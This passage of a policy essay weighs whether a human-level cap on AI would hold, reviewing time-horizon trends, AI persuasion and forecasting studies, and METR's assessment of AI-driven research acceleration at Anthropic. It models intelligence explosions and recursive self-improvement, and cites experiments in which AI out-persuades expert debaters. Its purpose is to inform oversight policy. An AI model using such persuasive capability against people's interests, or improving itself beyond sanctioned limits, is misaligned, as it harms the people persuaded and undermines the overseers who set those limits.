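*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper, gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and nearly two hours for o3 (early 2025). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of about 21,600, or about 14.4 doublings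 in seven years, so it doubled about every six months on average.

The time horizon has also been doubling faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) was describing METR's trend as a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year. At that pace, the 12-hour horizon of February would grow to close to 70 hours by December 2026, or nearly two working weeks.

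Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. She also warned against taking the estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks, so few were left that could distinguish between strong models.

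In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of that update, reports both fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it. This makes the measure hard to use for setting a cap, because it is least precise for the models a cap would affect.

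The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

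Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth up to 2024 may have been easier for this reason, but the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not, because that model had already passed 30 minutes.

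### Did progress speed up?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested for acceleration on four measures: METR's time horizon, an index combining many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part.

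Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% on its combined index from April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizon from October 2024.

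WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

Neither METR's horizon nor Epoch AI's index marks beginner or champion level, so they show how fast models are improving but not when models enter or leave the human range. For mathematics, a rough version of the AI Impacts method is possible. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, and thinks AI arguably reached the lower end only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. If the computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 2026 serves as the upper end, the crossing took about two years. Counting GPT-3.5 as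 already at beginner level in 2022 makes it about four. Both figures are much closer to ImageNet's three years than to the 49 for chess.

### What board games leave out

There are good reasons to expect a general-purpose model to cross the human range faster than chess programs did. One improvement in training can raise a language model's performance at law, programming and mathematics together, whereas a better chess program was no use for Go. Far more money now goes into each improvement. AI may also speed up its own development, which no chess program could do. But models learned much of what they know from human text, and the early gains from that may not continue above the level of the people who wrote it.

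The choice of tasks matters at least as much, because any list of completed crossings leaves out the tasks AI has not finished. Suppose AI reached beginner level at ten tasks in 2020, and will take three years to cross the human range on five of them and 30 years on the other five. A researcher who collects completed crossings in 2026 will find only the five fast ones and calculate an average of three years, although the average for all ten is 16.5 years. *The range of human intelligence* did include one unfinished task, physical manipulation, on which robots were still in the fumbling and slow part of the human range.

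METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, in that they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, like the tasks that suit reinforcement learning. METR found that models do worse on messier work, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

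METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is 1,000 times shorter than in programming is about ten doublings behind. It would reach today's programming level in a little over three years if the horizon doubled every four months, or in nearly six years if it doubled every seven. So even if every field progresses at the same rate, AI could pass the best programmers years before it passes the best people at work that can't be checked automatically.

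## How much room tasks leave above the best humans

How far AI can get beyond the best people depends partly on the task. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues, who built Chinook, proved that a game of draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The best human players were already close to perfect play, as Tinsley's six draws with Chinook suggest. Suppose a champion loses 2% of games to a perfect player and draws the rest. The perfect player then scores 51%, which by the Elo formula is a lead of about 7 points, and no future program can extend that lead.

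AlphaGo's 363-point gain in the months after it beat the top-ranked player suggests that Go left much more room above the best humans than draughts did. Similar progress in methods and hardware can therefore leave AI level with people at one game and far ahead of them at another. A cap on draughts programs would be pointless because the rules of the game already prevent them from getting far ahead of the best humans.

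### Limits that come from tests and from chance

Mistakes in a test also limit scores. If the answer key is wrong on 6% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 94%, and a person who shares the examiners' mistakes can score higher. This limit comes from the test rather than the subject, so correcting the key removes it.

With world events, the limit is chance. A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, then

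expected error = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

A forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by stating the right probability, but cannot reduce the second. If *p* is 0.7 and a human expert says 0.65, the expected error is 0.2125, of which 0.21 comes from chance. A perfect forecaster's expected error would be only about 1% lower.

However, the amount of chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the 70% is an average over two kinds of election, and the true probability is 90% in one kind and 50% in the other. A forecaster who can't tell them apart says 70% every time and has an expected error of 0.21, while one who can has an expected error of 0.17, about a fifth lower. An AI that reads or notices more than people do might be able to predict some events that look like pure chance to them.

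Other work has no maximum in sight. In mathematics, for example, there is always a harder theorem to prove.

### The case that most tasks leave little room

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks on which AI can do vastly better than people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that games like chess are exceptions. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising. If they are right about the tasks, a human-level cap would prevent little on most of them.

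Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that biology doesn't fix what people can do. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. People do have limitations, notably slowness, which is why machines dominate chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is irrelevant in most areas. Where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

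The rest of the argument is about chance. In many areas, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to that limit. They name two such areas and make a prediction about each:

- On forecasting, AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They add that this applies "particularly" to teams, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".
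- On persuasion, they make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

A tiny lead for AI wouldn't refute either prediction, and neither would AI beating one person working alone at forecasting. The second prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how much to allow for small human failings, such as limited patience in an argument.

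A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls the predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The evidence as of December 2026 falsifies neither prediction as worded, but it weakens the reasoning behind the one on persuasion.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the main experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

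The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose which issues everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

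| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a public tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. AI's lead in the last row comes from one experiment, and the other leads use AI's average over three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody reliably more persuasive than AI among the 275 debaters and members of the public.

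AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

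AI argued no better than a coached champion when it had to write at the same pace, so its lead came from speed and volume. It counts as superhuman at persuasion only if the definition of human level lets it reply faster and at greater length than people can. The result still fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that speed would be irrelevant in most areas. It also suggests that people aren't close to the maximum possible persuasiveness, since AI at full speed shifted opinion about 40% further than the coached debaters did.

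But people give up nothing when they change a rating, so these experiments don't test the prediction about self-interest. In a slightly better test, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test of this kind, with £20 at stake, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A real test would need people to do something they would normally refuse, which is hard to arrange ethically.

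When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Forecasting

The forecasting prediction has held up so far, but only narrowly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between professional forecasters and bots, which are AI models with software that gathers news and produces forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the ten best bots' forecasts into another.

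The bot team finished 1.25 points a question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team was 0.26 points behind in the summer contest, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The team had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. The top four individuals in the summer contest were still human.

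The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes a similar near-tie on another test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts for this test date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentions teams.

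Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. AI and superforecasters would score about the same if both mostly stayed close to the price, so their tie is weak evidence of how well they compare in independent judgment.

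AI may have caught up with people at forecasting because both are near the limit set by chance, or it may be about to overtake them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes using this question to test whether there is something special about human level, and expects a decisive answer within two years. He wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus contests support the claim that they equal top humans, but not yet that they beat them.

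There is already some evidence that the professionals and the bots aren't both at the limit. In the spring contest, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two sides were making different forecasts and roughly tying on average. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 80%, a forecast of 70% has a squared error 0.01 lower than the average of their two errors, whether or not the event happens. When two forecasters disagree but do equally well, the average of their forecasts can therefore beat both, so there is some room above them. The room may be small, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that a small improvement isn't meaningful.

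AI's clear advantages in forecasting are speed and price. Alexander asked an AI system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, and got an answer in five minutes for $8. A team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander thinks such profits come partly from betting on hundreds of markets a week, which doesn't require better judgment than the best humans have.

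### Mathematics and physics

In mathematics, AI has produced results that the best humans had failed to produce. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval*, a test of AI on theoretical physics, that AI agents recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids, and the "dying percolation conjecture", about random networks. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a Navier–Stokes solution since 2000.

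A problem can stay open because people have neglected it, even if it isn't hard. On a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Some changed only because somebody had rediscovered an old solution. But neglect is a poor explanation for why the Navier–Stokes problem stayed open, because it was famous and carried a large prize.

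Another possible explanation is that AI mostly searches quickly for counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. The Navier–Stokes result may partly fit this, since it shows that the equations can break down in finite time. The percolation result doesn't, because it is a general proof for grids in every dimension from two upwards.

The low cost of some solutions also suggests that they didn't come from sheer brute force. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that it described as having had "no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 a problem, in its announcement, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison points out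 that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems its model had failed to solve. Many failures would make the method less efficient, but it would still have found ten solutions that no person had.

AI doesn't beat every mathematician at every problem. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven out of ten research questions right, though newer models have come out since.

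The physics results mainly show speed, low cost and breadth. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different parts of theoretical physics. Each has an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Many adapt a calculation from a recent paper to a new case, for example from five dimensions to four. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write programs, got 49 right in a single run, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. None of the other four models solved the remaining problem.

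No physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems, so Astra's breadth is clearly superhuman. Its score can't show that it calculates better than the best specialist, because a specialist had already solved each problem and Astra was only one problem short of a perfect score. Mistakes in the answer key provide stronger evidence. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several other problems. After going back to the specialists, they found that the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors and Astra's answers were right. The uncorrected test would have hidden that Astra was more accurate than the specialists on those problems.

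### Why checkable work may be a special case

AI has an advantage in mathematics and physics calculations because the answers can be checked. Developers can reward correct answers during reinforcement learning, and a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes the check. Test designers also favour such work. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* includes only unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. Chandra and colleagues note that suitable questions are easier to write in quantum field theory, which is full of hard calculations, than in some other fields.

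Much of a physicist's work is constructing a theory, deciding which questions about it are interesting and turning one into a calculation that can be checked. Chandra and colleagues think current AI agents have poor taste in problems and aren't good at switching to an easier, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They base this on experience and conversations, which is weak evidence, but these shortcomings would help explain why AI working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026 despite its success in mathematics.

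AI can have plenty of room to surpass the best humans even at work that is hard to check. No computer program can certify that an argument is persuasive, yet AI was clearly more persuasive than the debaters when researchers measured the effect on thousands of people. Nobody has a comparable measurement for choosing research problems or judging a long-term strategy, so we can infer little from the results in mathematics about how good AI could get at either.

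Even in forecasting, where events eventually show who was right, small differences in skill take years to measure. The confidence interval from the spring Metaculus contest implies that the difference between the teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. To measure the average gap to within one point either way, Metaculus would need about (1.96 × 18)² ≈ 1,250 questions, or between 12 and 13 contests of the same size. At three contests a year, that would take about four years, and AI could be slightly better than the best human forecasters for much of that time before the results showed it.

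## Whether progress speeds up once AI does AI research

Even when a task allows performance far above that of the best humans, AI might take decades to reach it. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect much faster progress. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

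Good's argument doesn't establish how fast any of this would happen. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, even a brilliant designer slows down. Modern versions therefore compare how fast the designers improve with how fast the problems get harder. They also start with less capable AI than Good did, able to do the work of today's AI researchers and run in many copies. They mostly concern software, because a better training method can be in use within weeks, while new chip factories take years to build.

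### A model of the feedback loop

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured so that when *S* doubles, a developer needs half as much computation to reach the same capability. Let *E* be research effort. A simple growth model is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E*^*a* / *S*^*b*,

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* is how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

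While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, *E* depends on *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The simplest assumption is *E* = *cS*, with *c* another constant. Substituting this into the model gives

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *c*^*a* × *S*^(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is greater than *b*, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, software improves at a steady percentage rate. If *a* is smaller, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the last.

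The table works this out for *a* = 0.6, supposing that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement.

| *b* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 93% as long | 45 months |
| 0.6 | Equally long | 60 months |
| 0.75 | About 11% longer | 100 months |

In the accelerating case, progress that would otherwise take 60 months takes 45, which is less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. If the model held forever, software would become infinitely good after about 90 months. That is impossible, so some limit outside the model would stop the acceleration before then.

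A sudden change in *E* can matter more than the exponents. If replacing a few thousand human researchers with a far larger AI workforce makes software progress eight times as fast from the first day, the 45 months shrink to less than six, and the 100 months to about a year. A developer could then improve its software a thousandfold in about a year even though progress was slowing the whole time.

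Published estimates usually give the ratio *a*/*b*, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The middle of that range is 1.2, as in the table's first case. They thought fully automating AI research was about 60% likely to produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% likely to produce more than ten. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), at Epoch AI, estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, close to the table's last case, and more than 1 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. All these estimates come from years in which the numbers of researchers and computers both grew, but an AI workforce might grow much faster than the supply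 of computers its experiments need.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computation however clever the researcher is. Ryan Greenblatt's model of this, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

where R&D compute is the computation spent on experiments. If those shares also describe *E* in the growth model, and R&D compute stays fixed, then labour's exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33. That is below 0.5, so the table's accelerating case turns into a slowing one, in which each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the last.

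Some economists take the stricter view that computation limits how much research can speed up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast researchers would only halve the total time.

One reply is that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a developer can reach the same capability with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on the same machines, which would bring the exponent back to 0.6. This works for small experiments but less well for methods whose benefits appear only at a larger scale than anyone has tried. Another reply is that AI could waste fewer experiments by choosing them better, a skill researchers call "research taste".

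Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this year's evidence rules out the strictest view, because AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without computation limiting it. He still finds it plausible that computation will start to limit progress a bit later, and says an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

### How much research AI does at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computation. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of this research (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It distinguishes this from work on which AI "collaborates". When AI leads, it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical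 metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Earlier in the year, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

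None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity, not quality. Staff impressions also have problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used a model and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

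### What METR found

METR then examined the pace directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at the company. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

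Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The comparison period already includes most of the faster progress that Epoch AI says began in April 2024, so this doubling comes on top of the one that reasoning models brought.

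The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. Including other developers' models gives a figure of 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

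A slow stretch before late 2025 may also make the later rise look bigger than it is. The unreleased models point the other way. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then carried on at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models make that story untenable. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI repeatedly improving its own successors.)

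METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff saw "signs of life".

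### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Readers can therefore learn that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress from accelerating further, but not the reasoning behind that view, which matters most to the argument about experiments.

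According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from helping rival companies speed up. This is a fair concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI to progress more slowly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers wherever a redaction affected them. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

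In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

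Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold is a closer call than this suggests, because METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average that included a slow stretch, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate.

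### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra shows that the figure could be consistent with a company progressing only twice as fast.

Capability depends on software and training compute. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so any speed-up must come from software. If training compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much growth as software, software must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

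Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes software progress proportional to the square root of labour. To go two to three times as fast, a company therefore needs four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the company would need about ten times the original labour. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is a much bigger advantage than having ten times as many colleagues.

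This is a chain of assumptions, and Tadepalli disputes an important one. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company whose researchers have many more ideas has good reason to buy more compute for experiments too. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and R&D compute doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below half, not 80%. AI arguably still caused the rest, since it made the extra experiments worth running, but the distinction matters for forecasting because a company can't keep multiplying its experiment compute as fast as its AI workers. Tadepalli's objection also weakens Davidson's case against the strict bottleneck view, which relied on compute growth not having sped up.

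### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

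In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance at the time of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's estimate has since done the most to change their minds. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that, AI alone multiplies progress by about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

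They then made several forecasts by different methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

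The last method gives the earliest date partly because it includes the feedback from further automation. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they depend heavily on data from one company. The result also had a probability of under 4% in a model, which is a reason to doubt both the measurement and the model. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, as METR found across all developers, and AI again accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is only about 1.3 times. That would be near the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year, which Mowshowitz reports as 1.15 to 1.3.

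The group's forecasting record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Yet the speed-up from AI now looks five months ahead of the same scenario. The scenario therefore seems to have been too fast on benchmarks and too slow on how much AI helps researchers, which is a reason to treat its 2027 dates as uncertain without assuming that the real dates must be later.

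### What this does to a human-level cap

People built today's models without superhuman help, so an AI that is only as good as a human researcher can help build a better one. Many fast copies of it can do so sooner. Even if a cap keeps every model at the level of a good researcher, a developer can still run enough copies to form a research workforce larger than any company could hire.

AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research when, by METR's account, it couldn't yet do the most important parts alone. A cap at human level in AI research would therefore have allowed every model behind that speed-up. To prevent it, a regulator would need to set a lower limit for research ability than for other work, and apply it when a company first uses a model internally. A rule that takes effect on public release wouldn't cover models that are never released but help build their successors.

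If the cap did hold for every model, inside companies and out, the feedback loop would weaken somewhat because the AIs doing the research would stop getting smarter. But each software improvement would let the same computers run more of them, and they could keep finding better training methods that nobody was allowed to use at full scale. Anyone who later broke the cap, or lawfully raised it, would have all of those methods from the start.

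Faster progress also leaves less time to react. At twice its old pace, Anthropic made as much progress during METR's eleven weeks there as it used to make in about five months. Requiring a wait before a new model is allowed to help build its successors would give inspectors some of that time back.

Tadepalli instead favours limits on R&D compute, which AI labour can't supply. Anthropic calls computation "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But such a limit might have to be severe. In Greenblatt's model, a company can make up for losing half its R&D compute with about 76% more labour, so a regulator would have to cut R&D compute to about a seventeenth of its original level to cancel out a tenfold rise in labour. A smaller cut would be enough if compute is a stricter bottleneck than the model assumes.

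## Whether training on human work holds a system at human level

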